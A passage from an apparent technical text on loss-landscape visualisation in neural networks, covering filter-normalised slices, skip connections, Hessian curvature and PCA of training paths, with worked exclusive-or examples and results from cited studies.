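Batch normalisation complicates these plots because the averages it stores during training don't fit the weights between a slice's two endpoints. Lucas and colleagues recalculated the averages at each of 50 points with a full pass through the training data, so drawing one curve took as much data as training for 50 epochs.

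The line can also cover one part of a network at a time. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) moved a single block of layers in ResNet18 from its starting weights to its final ones and kept the rest at their final values. The error for the whole network stayed level until close to the end of the line, but for single blocks it fell steadily in some cases and rose before falling in others. Testing blocks separately can help find the layers where a change matters most, though the shape of the whole-network error curve predicted accuracy on new images poorly.

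Random directions give an impression of what happens when many weights change slightly at once, but they are a poor way to find a route downhill. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Li and Zhan, 2024) reports that the measured angles between random directions and the downhill direction were all between about 89.75 and 90.25 degrees. Random slices are therefore more useful around a finished solution than halfway through training. An alternative is to slice along directions of extreme curvature, which requires the Hessian.

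For the same reason, random directions can't show the path that training took. When Li and colleagues plotted a path on a random plane, the path hardly moved. They recommend using principal components, calculated from the differences between the weights after each pass through the data and the final weights. The first two components captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in their paths. Kordos and Duch typically found about 95% in small networks with S-shaped units. The rest of the variation lies outside the plane, so the height drawn at a point on the path generally differs from the network's error at that step.

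These slices can show why a training curve levels off. In some runs with small batches and weight decay, Li and colleagues saw the training path circle the solution at nearly constant error while the step size was large. When they reduced the step size, the path turned sharply and dropped into a nearby minimum. The training curve alone would not have ruled out a plateau.

Kordos and Duch used principal components to compare the error surfaces of networks of different sizes. The surface consisted of a few flat areas joined by slopes when the network had no hidden layer, and adding one produced ravines that ran outward from the centre. Large level areas also appeared when a network for a simple flower-classification task had 100 hidden units instead of four. As a warning sign, they suggest checking whether the training path varies over 100 times more along the first component than along the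 second. Such a path is following a very narrow ravine, and training can easily fail.

A plane through three solutions shows whether they lie in the same valley. Let A be the exclusive-or solution with hidden units $f(x_1 + x_2)$ and $f(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, let B be its copy with the two units swapped, and let C be the solution in which the second unit of A has a bias of −1.5 and an outgoing weight of −4. Halfway between A and B, the error is 6.75. A fraction $t$ of the way from A to C, only the output for (1, 1) is wrong, by $t(1-t)$, so the error is $t^2(1-t)^2$ and never exceeds 0.0625. The plane through all three points would therefore show a high ridge between A and B but only a slight rise between A and C. The slight rise appears because the valley floor is curved and the straight line from A to C cuts across the bend.

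The third point doesn't have to be a solution. Lucas and colleagues drew a plane through one solution and two random starting points, only one of which had led to it. The error fell steadily along the straight line from each starting point to the solution. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, joined two solutions with a curve that bends towards a third point, and moved that point until the error was almost constant along the curve. The curve lies in the plane through the three points and goes around a high barrier that the straight line between the solutions crosses.

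### Filter normalisation

Random slices around two minima can look very different even if the networks at those minima compute the same function. For a ReLU unit, $f(cz) = c\,f(z)$ whenever $c$ is positive. We can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output.

The weights in the two-weight model can be rescaled in the same way. Both $v = w = 1$ and $v = 10$, $w = 0.1$ are solutions. Raising $w$ by 0.1 increases the error to 0.01 at the first solution and to 1 at the second. A slice with steps of fixed length would make the second minimum look much sharper, only because $w$ is smaller there.

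Li and colleagues introduced filter normalisation to correct for this. A filter is the set of incoming weights of one unit or, in a convolutional layer, a small pattern of weights that the layer applies all over the image. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for every weight. Together these numbers form a direction $d$.
2. Split $d$ into parts $d_{i,j}$, one for each filter $j$ in each layer $i$.
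3. Rescale each part so that it has the same length as the weights $\theta_{i,j}$ of its filter:

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_{i,j}\rVert$$

4. Repeat this with new random numbers for the second direction.
5. Compute the error over the grid, leaving the batch normalisation parameters unchanged.

For example, the second hidden unit in solution A has input weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. If we count the bias as part of the filter, the filter's length is 1.73. Suppose the random part for this unit is (0.5, −1.2, 0.3), which has length 1.33. Rescaling it to length 1.73 gives (0.65, −1.56, 0.39). If the unit's weights and bias were ten times larger, the rescaled part would be too.

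A grid value of $\alpha = 0.1$ now moves every filter by 10% of its own length. In the two-weight model, raising $w$ by 10% gives an error of 0.01 at both solutions, so the false difference disappears. The correction works well when a whole layer changes scale, but only partly when a single unit does, because that unit's outgoing weights share their filters with those of other units.

### Batch size

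Li and colleagues show that slices can be misleading without this correction. They trained a nine-layer image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 or 8,192 images and plotted the error along the line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch minimum sharp. With weight decay, it was the other way round, but the small-batch network was more accurate on new images in both cases.

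The sizes of the weights explain the reversal. In each pass through the data, training makes about 390 updates with small batches but only six or seven with large ones. More updates make the weights larger without weight decay and smaller with it. In both cases, the solution with the smaller weights looked sharper.

After filter normalisation, the large-batch minima looked slightly sharper than the small-batch ones, which matched their higher error on new images. A 56-layer network with weight decay misclassified 5.9% of test images when trained in batches of 128 and 10.6% when trained in batches of 4,096. The slices show how quickly the error rises around a solution, which a training curve can't. But they are weak evidence that sharpness causes the extra mistakes, partly because Li and colleagues chose this normalisation over a layer-by-layer version for its better match with test error.

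### Depth and skip connections

In their best-known experiment, Li and colleagues compared 20-, 56- and 110-layer residual networks (ResNets) with copies that lacked the skip connections. They trained all the networks on CIFAR-10 and drew filter-normalised random slices around the solutions.

| Layers | Skip connections | Final training error (cross-entropy) | Misclassified test images | Appearance of the slice |
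|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 0.017 | 7.4% | Smooth bowl |
| 20 | No | 0.025 | 8.2% | Mostly a smooth bowl |
| 56 | Yes | 0.004 | 5.9% | Smooth bowl |
| 56 | No | 0.024 | 10.8% | Irregular, with many bumps |
| 110 | Yes | 0.002 | 5.8% | Smooth bowl |
| 110 | No | 0.258 | 16.4% | Even more irregular, and very steep |

The two deepest networks without skip connections started with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The final errors already show that depth causes trouble without skip connections. A possible reason, based on the slices, is that over large areas the downhill direction doesn't point towards the solution.

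Li and colleagues also use the slices to explain why training is hard to start in some networks. In the well-behaved networks, the bowl extends up to an error of 4 or more. Random starting weights usually give an error below 2.5, so training probably starts inside the bowl. In the deep networks without skip connections, the bowl ends at a lower error, and training may start among the bumps. A 156-layer network without skip connections failed to train at all, which fits this explanation. But the explanation remains a conjecture because the starting weights don't lie on these slices. Li, Li and Zhan also found the bumps mostly at errors higher than random guessing would give.

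When Li and colleagues gave the 56-layer networks two, four or eight times as many filters per layer, the irregularities disappeared and the minima became flatter. Adding weights through width therefore made the picture smoother, even though adding them through depth had made it rougher in networks without skip connections. This agrees with what Bosman and colleagues found for handwritten digits.

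These networks use ReLU units, but none of their folds stand out on the smooth slices, as we would expect with 50,000 training images.

A random slice can look like a bowl even where the surface curves sharply downward in some direction, because the curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all the curvatures of the surface. If 999 curvatures are 1 and one is −100, the average is still about 0.9. To check for this, Li and colleagues calculated the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian at the points of each slice, and mapped the size of the most negative eigenvalue relative to the largest positive one. The ratio was close to zero where the slices looked like bowls, and below 1% over a large area for DenseNet, another network with skip connections. It was high in the irregular areas. This suggests that the surface had no strong downward curvature where the slices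 looked like bowls.

When the slices were repeated with new random directions, ten curves for the nine-layer network had almost the same shape. For the 56-layer network without skip connections, the details changed but the surface was irregular every time.

### Jumps in spiking networks

Slices are especially useful when they help identify a specific cause of a training problem. *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes* (Memmesheimer and Klos, 2026) studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. In the usual leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a tiny change to a weight can make a pulse appear or vanish and disrupt everything that follows. In quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, the timing of the pulses changes continuously with the weights.

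They searched for good training settings for both types of network, then trained each type ten times to recognise spoken digits. The quadratic networks reached an average accuracy of 90.1% on new recordings, and the leaky ones 79.2%. To find out why, they drew slices with $u$ pointing from the start to the end of training and $v$ pointing in the direction in which the path varied most after movement along $u$ was removed. Both ends of the path then lie exactly on the plane, which isn't guaranteed with ordinary principal components.

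For a single recording, the leaky network's slice had many fragments, and the error jumped at their boundaries. The quadratic network's slice had fewer fragments, and its error changed sharply but without jumps. When Memmesheimer and Klos averaged over 1,000 recordings, the quadratic network's surface looked smooth, which supports the idea that folds fade when many samples contribute. The leaky network's jumps became smaller but didn't disappear, and its gradient still changed direction erratically from point to point.

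In close-ups, the boundaries seem to coincide with changes in the order of the pulses. The accuracy curves alone could not have revealed this. Memmesheimer and Klos also checked the explanation without using the plane. In the quadratic networks, the error changed more gradually from one training step to the next, as expected if their gradients are a better guide.

### Smooth slices in physics-informed networks

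A physics-informed neural network represents the solution of a differential equation, and its training error measures how well the output satisfies the equation. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard used small tanh networks to study a simple one-dimensional equation and the twisting of a rubber-like disc. For each problem, they compared the squared residual (the squared difference between the two sides of the equation) with an energy that is lowest at the true solution.

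Some of the random slices around random starting weights contained saddles, but all the slices around the solutions were smooth bowls. The error fell steadily from start to end in all 60 runs of the one-dimensional problem. The disc problem had two exceptions, both with the squared residual. The first two principal components captured more than 90% of the variation in every training path analysed, and the surface also looked simple on the planes they span. These slices give some reason to doubt many researchers' expectation that such networks have rough error surfaces.

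The random slices cover only a small area, however. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard used directions of length 1 without filter normalisation, and moved at most one unit along each. In the one-dimensional problem, the trained weight vector had a length of about 8, so they changed the weights by at most about an eighth of that length in each direction. Filter-normalised slices often extend to the full length of the weight vector.

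One test compared the two error measures using 100 new random points at each position on the grid, since physics-informed networks often train on randomly chosen points. The slice for the energy looked like pure noise, while the slice for the squared residual became rough but was still a bowl. At the solution, the residual is close to zero at every point, so the choice of points hardly matters. The energy varies from point to point even there, and its variance was about 100,000 times larger. A training curve computed on a fixed set of points would not show this variation.

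They also drew slices in chosen directions. In the one-dimensional problem, the 20 units of the last hidden layer produced only 11 to 13 independent functions, depending on the error measure, so some combinations of changes to their outgoing weights left the output the same. A slice along one of these combinations showed a straight trench with a level floor, which the random slices did not show. The trench was much like the level lines that copied units create.

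In the disc problem, plain gradient descent got stuck at too high an energy with both network sizes tested, while Adam reached the solution. This failure was clear from the training curves but not from the slices, which were smooth. The slices were centred on solutions that Adam had found, so they were unlikely to show where another method would get stuck.

### Adam and Muon

Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, compared Adam with Muon for recognising objects from sets of points in three-dimensional space. Muon gave higher test accuracy for all three types of network, by 2 to 5 percentage points on average over four runs. They drew the slices for the run closest to the average accuracy for each method, to avoid comparing an unusually good run with an unusually bad one.

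The slice for PointNet, one of the three networks, was smoother around the Muon solution and more irregular around the Adam solution. This might suggest that Muon finds flatter minima, but the curvatures at the solutions were much higher with Muon:

| Network | Largest curvature with Adam | Largest curvature with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 27 | 129 |
| PointNet | 33 | 714 |
| DGCNN | 12 | 136 |

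The sum of all the curvatures was also about 4 to 15 times higher with Muon. Both results can be right, because the Hessian describes the surface at a single point, while the slice covers a much larger area, and random directions rarely line up with the few steepest ones. A valley with steep but regular sides could therefore have high curvature and still look smooth on a slice. Stupariu and Manolache treat the slices as qualitative, because they show only a small part of the surface. The slices suggest that the two methods ended in different kinds of region, which can't be seen from the accuracy figures, but they don't explain why Muon was more accurate.

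## Where two-dimensional pictures mislead

Each height on a slice is the network's actual error at one setting of its weights, but the slice can mislead us about the rest of the surface. Even the exclusive-or network has nine weights, so a slice over two of them leaves out seven directions, and the surface can behave quite differently along those.

### Bowls, ridges and flat patches

In the 2-2-1 exclusive-or network with linear hidden units, $f(z) = z$, the output is a linear function of the six first-layer weights if the outgoing weights stay fixed. The squared error is then convex in those six weights, meaning the error halfway between two points is never above the average of the errors at those points. Every slice over two first-layer weights is therefore a bowl or a trough. Most other pairs of weights also give convex slices, because the formula for the output multiplies two weights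 together only when one leads into a hidden unit and the other leads out of the same unit, as in six of the 36 pairs.

The surface itself isn't convex. With $b_1 = 1$, $v_1 = 0.5$ and all other weights at zero, the output is 0.5 for every input and the error is 1, the lowest that a linear network can reach. Flipping both signs, to $b_1 = -1$ and $v_1 = -0.5$, gives the same output and error. Halfway between these two minima, all nine weights are zero, the output is 0 and the error is 2. This hump doesn't appear in the plots of the 30 convex pairs.

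The slice over $b_1$ and $v_1$ does contain the hump, but it misleads in another way. On this slice the error is $1 + (2v_1b_1 - 1)^2$, and every path from one minimum to the other must cross a line where $v_1b_1 = 0$ and the error is 2. The minima seem to lie in separate valleys. But if we also use the output bias $c$, the error never has to rise:

1. Raise $c$ from 0 to 0.5 while lowering $v_1$ from 0.5 to 0. The output stays at 0.5.
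2. Move $b_1$ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while $v_1$ is zero.
3. Lower $c$ back to 0 while moving $v_1$ to −0.5. The output again stays at 0.5.

Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found similar detours in image-recognition networks. The error rose to a high level along the straight line between two solutions. They divided the line into segments and, at each division, minimised the error using only movements perpendicular to the line. Joining the resulting points gave a path with low error throughout, and the method also worked for larger groups of solutions. So the height of a ridge between two solutions on a slice is only an upper limit on the height of the barrier between them.

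Flat patches are just as easy to misread, because the error can still slope along the weights that the slice holds fixed. On the lowest patch of the ReLU slice, with error 1.206, the slope is −2.04 along the output bias, −0.48 along the second hidden unit's outgoing weight, and between −0.16 and 0.21 along the other five. One gradient descent step in all nine weights, with $h = 0.1$, lowers the error to 0.94. The highest patch, with error 2.04, looks equally flat on the slice, but gradient descent from there can end at the bad minimum described earlier.

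A slice can also miss solutions. Without a ReLU at the output, zero error on exclusive-or requires satisfying four equations, one per sample, which two free weights generally can't do. Fort and Jastrzebski model the low-error regions of larger networks as sets that extend far in most directions and are narrow in relatively few. A random slice generally meets such a set only if the slice has at least as many dimensions as the set has narrow directions. They counted about 300 narrow directions at the solutions of a small network trained on pictures of clothing, so a random plane that doesn't start from a solution is very unlikely to contain one.

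### Why random slices hide saddles

Suppose the Hessian at a critical point has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_N$. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1, with components $u_i$ along the eigenvectors. The curvature along $u$ is

$$\kappa(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i u_i^2$$

The squares $u_i^2$ add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, so that average is $1/N$. The average curvature along random directions is therefore the mean of the eigenvalues, $\bar\lambda$.

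To find the spread, we need two more averages. For a random direction, $u_i^4$ averages $3/(N(N+2))$, and $u_i^2u_j^2$ averages $1/(N(N+2))$ when $i$ and $j$ differ. Squaring the sum above, averaging it and subtracting $\bar\lambda^2$ gives the variance

$$\frac{2}{N+2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i^2 - \bar\lambda^2\right)$$

At a saddle with 990 eigenvalues of 1 and ten of −1, the curvature along a random direction has a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.009. The curvature is negative only if more than half of the direction's squared length lies in the ten dimensions with eigenvalue −1, and the chance of that is less than 1 in $10^{140}$. A random direction therefore practically always leads up, even though the surface curves down along ten perpendicular directions.

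The small spread also explains why repeated random slices tend to look alike. Their similarity is good evidence that the average is right, but weak evidence that the picture is complete.

A slice over two random directions looks like a saddle if its own two principal curvatures have opposite signs. If the surface has many curvatures and no small group of them dominates, the chance of this is approximately

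$$P \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2}{4\sum\lambda_i^2}\right)$$

Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated such slices for artificial saddles. With 500 eigenvalues of 1 and 500 of −1, about 70% of the slices looked like saddles, close to the formula's 71%. With 1,000 positive and 800 negative eigenvalues, only about 0.5% of 10,000 slices looked like saddles (the formula gives 0.3%), so a modest majority of upward directions is enough to hide hundreds of downward ones.

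Real networks show the same effect. In *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) trained two image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 and calculated the extreme curvatures of the error surface where training stopped.

| Network | Weights | Most negative curvature | Largest positive curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 855,770 | −16.4 | 5,007.9 |
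| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,298 | −109.1 | 1,937.5 |

Random slices with filter normalisation showed a minimum in both cases, while slices along the two eigenvectors for these curvatures showed a saddle. In DenseNet-121, moving 0.2 along the downward direction reduced the training error to less than a tenth of its value, but the error on test images was large there, so the move was useful only for lowering the training error. In ResNet-56, the possible gain was small.

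These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' curvature maps, because the downward curvature for ResNet-56 is about 0.3% of the largest upward one and would count as almost zero on those maps. Böttcher and Wheeler also dispute Li and colleagues' statement that the principal curvatures of a random slice are weighted averages of the surface's curvatures, but averaging can hide a saddle whether or not that statement is correct. It seems correct when the slice's two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, because each principal curvature of the slice is then $\kappa(u)$ for some direction $u$ in its plane.

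Averaging can even make a point on a slope look like the bottom of a well. Suppose a surface has 1,000 weights and its error is the sum of the squares of the first 100. At a point where the first weight is 1 and the rest are zero, the error is 1, and setting that weight to zero would reduce the error to zero. But a random step of length 3 raises the error by about 0.9, give or take 0.2, so nearly every random direction leads up by a similar amount. Fort and Jastrzebski describe this effect for an artificial surface and report that real networks look the same when probed at random.

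A slice therefore can't replace a measurement of curvature. Stupariu and Manolache used both to compare Adam with Muon, and concluded that slices and curvature measurements describe related but different properties of the surface.

### An apparent channel

A slice can show a valley that gradient descent would leave immediately. If we add a third weight $u$ to the two-weight model, so that the error is $(vw - 1)^2 + u^2$, the slice over $w$ and $u$ at $v = 0$ has error $1 + u^2$. This is a straight, infinitely long valley with a level floor. But the slope along $v$ is $-2w$, so gradient descent moves out of the slice towards lower error from every point on the floor except $w = 0$.

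Martinelli and colleagues ran into this problem while looking for channels to infinity. They trained a 4-3-1 network to a minimum and copied one of its hidden units to make a 4-4-1 network. Moving along one axis of their slice shifted outgoing weight from one copy to the other, and the second axis followed the direction of most negative curvature. The line of critical points appeared as a ridge with what looked like a channel on each side.

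To check, they nudged the weights off the ridge in each direction and followed the gradient in all the weights. On one side, the weights entered a channel where the error kept falling very slowly, while on the other they reached an ordinary minimum with finite weights. The cross-sections of the slice had already given some reason for doubt, because the error on that second side did not fall continually, but only the runs in the full weight space could resolve it.

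### Planes made to order

Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, reversed the usual procedure by starting with a black-and-white picture and searching for a plane on which the error surface resembles it. Three lists of weights define the plane: one for a corner of the picture, one for the step to the right and one for the step upwards. Each pixel corresponds to one setting of the network's weights. The search used Adam to adjust all three lists together, lowering the error at black pixels and raising it, up to a cap, at white ones.

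In the error surface of a small image-recognition network, the search found practically every picture of reasonable size it was given, usually at 50 by 50 pixels. When the network's data were images of clothing, the pattern looked almost the same whether the error was computed on training or test images.

This is less surprising given that the search could adjust about 450,000 numbers to match 2,500 pixels, since the layer sizes imply a network of roughly 150,000 weights. Skorokhodov and Burtsev also found random patterns harder to fit when the network used batch normalisation, and concluded that it makes the surface smoother. They may be right, but their search method was poorly suited to batch normalisation and needed a workaround, so the comparison is less reliable.

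Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, prove that such planes exist for every dataset and every smooth pattern if the network is large enough. Their construction is easy to follow for exclusive-or and a deep ReLU network:

1. Set all the input weights of the first hidden layer to zero. The data now have no effect, so the network gives the same output $p$ for all four samples, and the error is $2p^2 + 2(p-1)^2 = 1 + (2p-1)^2$.
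2. Take two first-layer biases, $h_1$ and $h_2$, as the axes of the slice, and let both run from 0 to 1. They pass unchanged through their ReLU units, so the later layers receive $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if these were the data.
3. Choose the later weights so that $p$ depends on $h_1$ and $h_2$ in whatever way produces the picture. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so it can produce any smooth picture.

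To draw a ring, let $r$ be the distance from the centre of the slice and make the later layers compute $p = 0.5 + 5(r^2 - 0.09)$. The error is then $1 + 100(r^2 - 0.09)^2$. The slice shows a circular valley at $r = 0.3$ with error 1, around a central hill with error 1.81 at its top. Both axes are single weights, so even the slices that are easiest to interpret can contain a pattern chosen in advance.

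The network does not solve exclusive-or at any point on the ring, because it ignores its inputs. A second version of the proof removes this limitation by setting the input weights to zero only for the units that carry $h_1$ and $h_2$, while the other units pass on information about the sample. If $T$ is the height we want at some point of the picture, the later layers can output the target plus $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{T}$ for each sample. Each of the four squared errors is then $T/4$, so the total is $T$, and the network solves the task wherever $T$ is zero.

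Patterns from the first version can carry over to test data. If the network ignores its inputs, the error depends only on how often each target occurs, and those proportions are usually about the same in the test set. This probably doesn't fully explain the experiments, since a network can't reach a low error on ten classes of clothing without using the images. Czarnecki and colleagues expect patterns from the second version to carry over too, but don't prove it.

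Neither result shows what a typical slice looks like or what training encounters. In the experiments, the researchers searched for their planes, and the proof sets some first-layer weights to exactly zero, which has probability zero under random initialization. Skorokhodov and Burtsev say that a slice around an arbitrary minimum generally shows a pit surrounded by irregular hills. The results do mean that an odd shape on a single slice is weak evidence about a network unless we know how the researchers chose the directions.

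### Straight lines from start to finish

Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the task was easy from the steady fall in error along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones. Vlaar and Frankle tested this inference by changing how they trained ResNet18, mostly one feature at a time. They recorded the accuracy on new images and the shape of the error along the line, including any barrier, meaning a stretch where the error rises.

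| Change | Error along the line | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on another image collection | No barrier | Better |
| Remove batch normalisation | No barrier | Worse |
| Use a fixed learning rate of 0.01 | Level stretch | Better |
| Use more weight decay | Level stretch | Worse |
| Add layers | Higher barriers for single blocks | Better |

The shape of the line doesn't predict accuracy on new images. That accuracy is only an imperfect test of how easy training was, since a network can fit its training data easily and still do badly on new images. Vlaar and Frankle point out that using less training data makes the data easier to fit but lowers accuracy on new images.

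In another, more direct experiment, they took runs whose line had a barrier, set the weights to the highest point of the barrier and trained from there. Although the error at these points was higher than at a random start, training was faster, reached higher accuracy and produced a new line without a barrier.

The training settings can also create a barrier. Lucas and colleagues trained small image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent and batch normalisation, and kept only the runs that reached a training error below 0.1. With learning rates up to 0.1, the error never rose along the line. It rose in 83% of the runs at a learning rate of 1 and in all of them at 3. The larger learning rates led to different solutions, so a rise along the line describes only that pair of endpoints, and other pairs for the same task can have none.

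*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) traces level stretches to the biases. If the starting weights are close to zero, then a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, every weight is about $\alpha$ times its final value. A signal that passes through five layers shrinks by a factor of $\alpha^5$, but the output bias shrinks only by $\alpha$. Halfway along, the signal is at 1/32 of its final strength and the bias at 1/2. The output hardly depends on the input, so the error stays close to what guessing would give. The paper proves for a simplified network that this produces a level stretch followed by a steady fall, though training itself may never have crossed a plateau.

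### Smooth curves from random steps

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that a random walk, which takes no account of the error, traces a smooth arc when plotted on its first two principal components. Plots of training paths often show the same kind of curve, so the arc alone does not show that training is moving towards a minimum.

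For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the $k$-th principal component accounts for a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variation. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The position along the $k$-th component at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. If we write $\theta = \pi t/n$, the first two coordinates are proportional to $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the walk traces a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched this closely.

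Two dimensions capture 76% of the variation in the random walk, which is within the 40% to 90% range that led Li and colleagues to conclude that training paths are very low-dimensional. The comparison is rough because they measured differences from the final weights instead of from the average, but the percentage alone is not enough to establish that a path is simple or directed.

A better sign of direction is a first component that explains well over 61% of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found such a component when they trained ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, on a large image dataset. The other components looked much like those of a random walk, so the network seems to have drifted steadily in one direction while wandering in the rest.

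They also worked out what happens in a bowl, where each step removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to the bottom and adds a random movement. In many dimensions, the walk settles at an almost constant distance from the bottom,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

measured in lengths of the random movement. For $\alpha = 0.01$ this is about 7.1. The walk then wanders around the bottom at that distance and practically never returns to it. This may be what Li and colleagues saw when some training paths circled a solution until they reduced the step size.

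If the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the walk travels furthest along the flattest directions, so these dominate the principal components. A plane of principal components can therefore leave out the steepest directions, even though they limit the step size.

### What a slice can establish

A slice can establish conclusions that need only one example. If any point on the slice has a lower error than the centre, the centre isn't a global minimum. The hump between the two mirror-image minima proves that the surface isn't convex. A low path between two solutions proves that they are connected at that level of error. A slice can't establish that no lower point or no low path exists, because those conclusions depend on every direction.

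A two-dimensional picture also shows the error accurately along any straight line between two points in its plane because, as Lucas and colleagues note, the line never leaves the plane. They used this to examine RoBERTa, a language model, which they trained twice on Esperanto text. The error fell steadily along all four lines from the two starting points to the two solutions. This result is exact up to the spacing of the plotted points, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the surface.

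Random slices are useful for estimating averages. Böttcher and Wheeler fit a parabola to the error along each of many random lines and average the results to estimate the sum of all the curvatures without computing the Hessian. For a saddle with 800 eigenvalues of 1 and 200 of −1, the sum is 600. An estimate from a single line is typically off by about 45, and the average over 1,000 lines by about 1.4. The lines must be short enough for a parabola to fit.

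Over longer distances, random slices measure how well a network tolerates random changes to its weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses slices this way, plotting the performance of language models with 7 to 8 billion weights along single directions. A curve along a random direction is a reasonable guide to the effect of random disturbances of the same size, but a poor guide to the effect of further training, which moves the weights in directions that are far from random.

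## Measurements that show what a slice leaves out

Drawing more slices shows more of the surface. *FuNNscope* (Doknic and Möller, 2022) plots the error against each weight in turn, starting from many points, and overlays the curves for each weight. This gives a fairly complete picture of a network with a few dozen weights. But each curve varies only one weight, so the curves through a single point can hide a saddle, as they do in the exclusive-or network with direct links. Curves through neighbouring points can help reveal it, but nobody can inspect the curves for a million weights. Measuring the surface of a larger network therefore requires a search for the important directions and paths.

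### Curvature without the full Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For ResNet-56, with 855,770 weights, that is about 730 billion entries, or 2.9 terabytes at four bytes each. We can find its eigenvalues without storing it, because the algorithms only need its product with one direction $d$ at a time. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $d$:

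$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla E(\theta+\epsilon d) - \nabla E(\theta-\epsilon d)}{2\epsilon}$$

Estimating the product of the Hessian and a direction $d$ takes two gradient computations, one a small step $\epsilon$ along $d$ and one the same step backward. At the saddle of the two-weight error $(vw-1)^2$, where both weights are zero, take $d = (1, 1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Both slopes are −0.198 at (0.1, 0.1) and 0.198 at (−0.1, −0.1). Subtracting the second gradient from the first and dividing by $2\epsilon$ gives (−1.98, −1.98), close to the exact product, (−2, −2). Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients for training, can also compute the product without this approximation.

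Repeatedly multiplying a random direction by the Hessian, and rescaling it each time, turns it towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in size. In a trained network, this is often the steepest upward curvature. To find the strongest downward curvature, Böttcher and Wheeler subtract this first eigenvalue from every eigenvalue and search again. For ResNet-56, the two extreme curvatures of 5,007.9 and −16.4 become 0 and −5,024.3, so the downward one is now the largest in size. Repeated multiplication would now be slow, because the curvatures near zero have moved to about −5,008, close in size to −5,024.3, so they use the faster Lanczos method. Slices along the two eigenvectors revealed the saddles that random slices had hidden.

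These measurements can miss folds. The surface may curve gently on either side of a ReLU fold, with the sharp bend entirely in the jump between the two slopes, which automatic differentiation does not include. At $a = 0.3$, $b = -0.21$ on the exclusive-or slice, just beside the valley crease at $b = -0.2$, the exact curvature along $b$ is 0.32. The two-gradient formula gives about 6.7 with $\epsilon = 0.05$, because the steps reach across the fold, but 0.32 with $\epsilon = 0.005$.

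The step size also matters in smoother networks. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, applied the formula to a language model with 160 million weights. A few large eigenvalues stood out clearly for $\epsilon$ between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and 0.01 the eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix. Anyone reporting curvatures found this way should therefore check more than one step size.

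### The whole spectrum

The Lanczos method can also estimate how all the eigenvalues are distributed. It starts from a random direction, computes $m$ Hessian-vector products, and returns $m$ representative eigenvalues, each with a share, where the shares add up to 1. A random direction has, on average, the same squared component along every eigenvector, so each share estimates the fraction of eigenvalues near that value. In a network with a million weights, a representative eigenvalue of −0.5 with a share of 0.02 would stand for about 20,000 directions of downward curvature.

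*PyHessian* (2019) introduced software that computes the largest eigenvalues, the sum of all eigenvalues and this spectrum. All three measures indicated that removing skip connections made the error surface slightly rougher.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how curvature was distributed across a language model with about 150 million weights, which no two-dimensional slice could have shown. They used 1,200 products per spectrum, enough to resolve eigenvalues up to about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. This required about 750 gigabytes of memory, spread over 16 graphics processors. With small and medium batches, the largest curvatures formed a separate group, roughly as numerous as the 8,192 word pieces in the model's vocabulary, and lay mostly in the final layer. The smaller curvatures were spread across all the layers and followed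 the same pattern at every batch size.

The group also found negative eigenvalues. After allowing for Adam's rescaling of the weights, the strongest downward curvatures were as large as the upward ones at a medium batch size and much larger at a large one. The downward-curving directions belonged almost entirely to one type of hidden layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect that some units there are nearly dead. The gradients of such units would be tiny, so Adam would divide by numbers close to zero and magnify the curvature. Cai and colleagues found much weaker downward curvature in their language models, so the effect may depend on the training settings.

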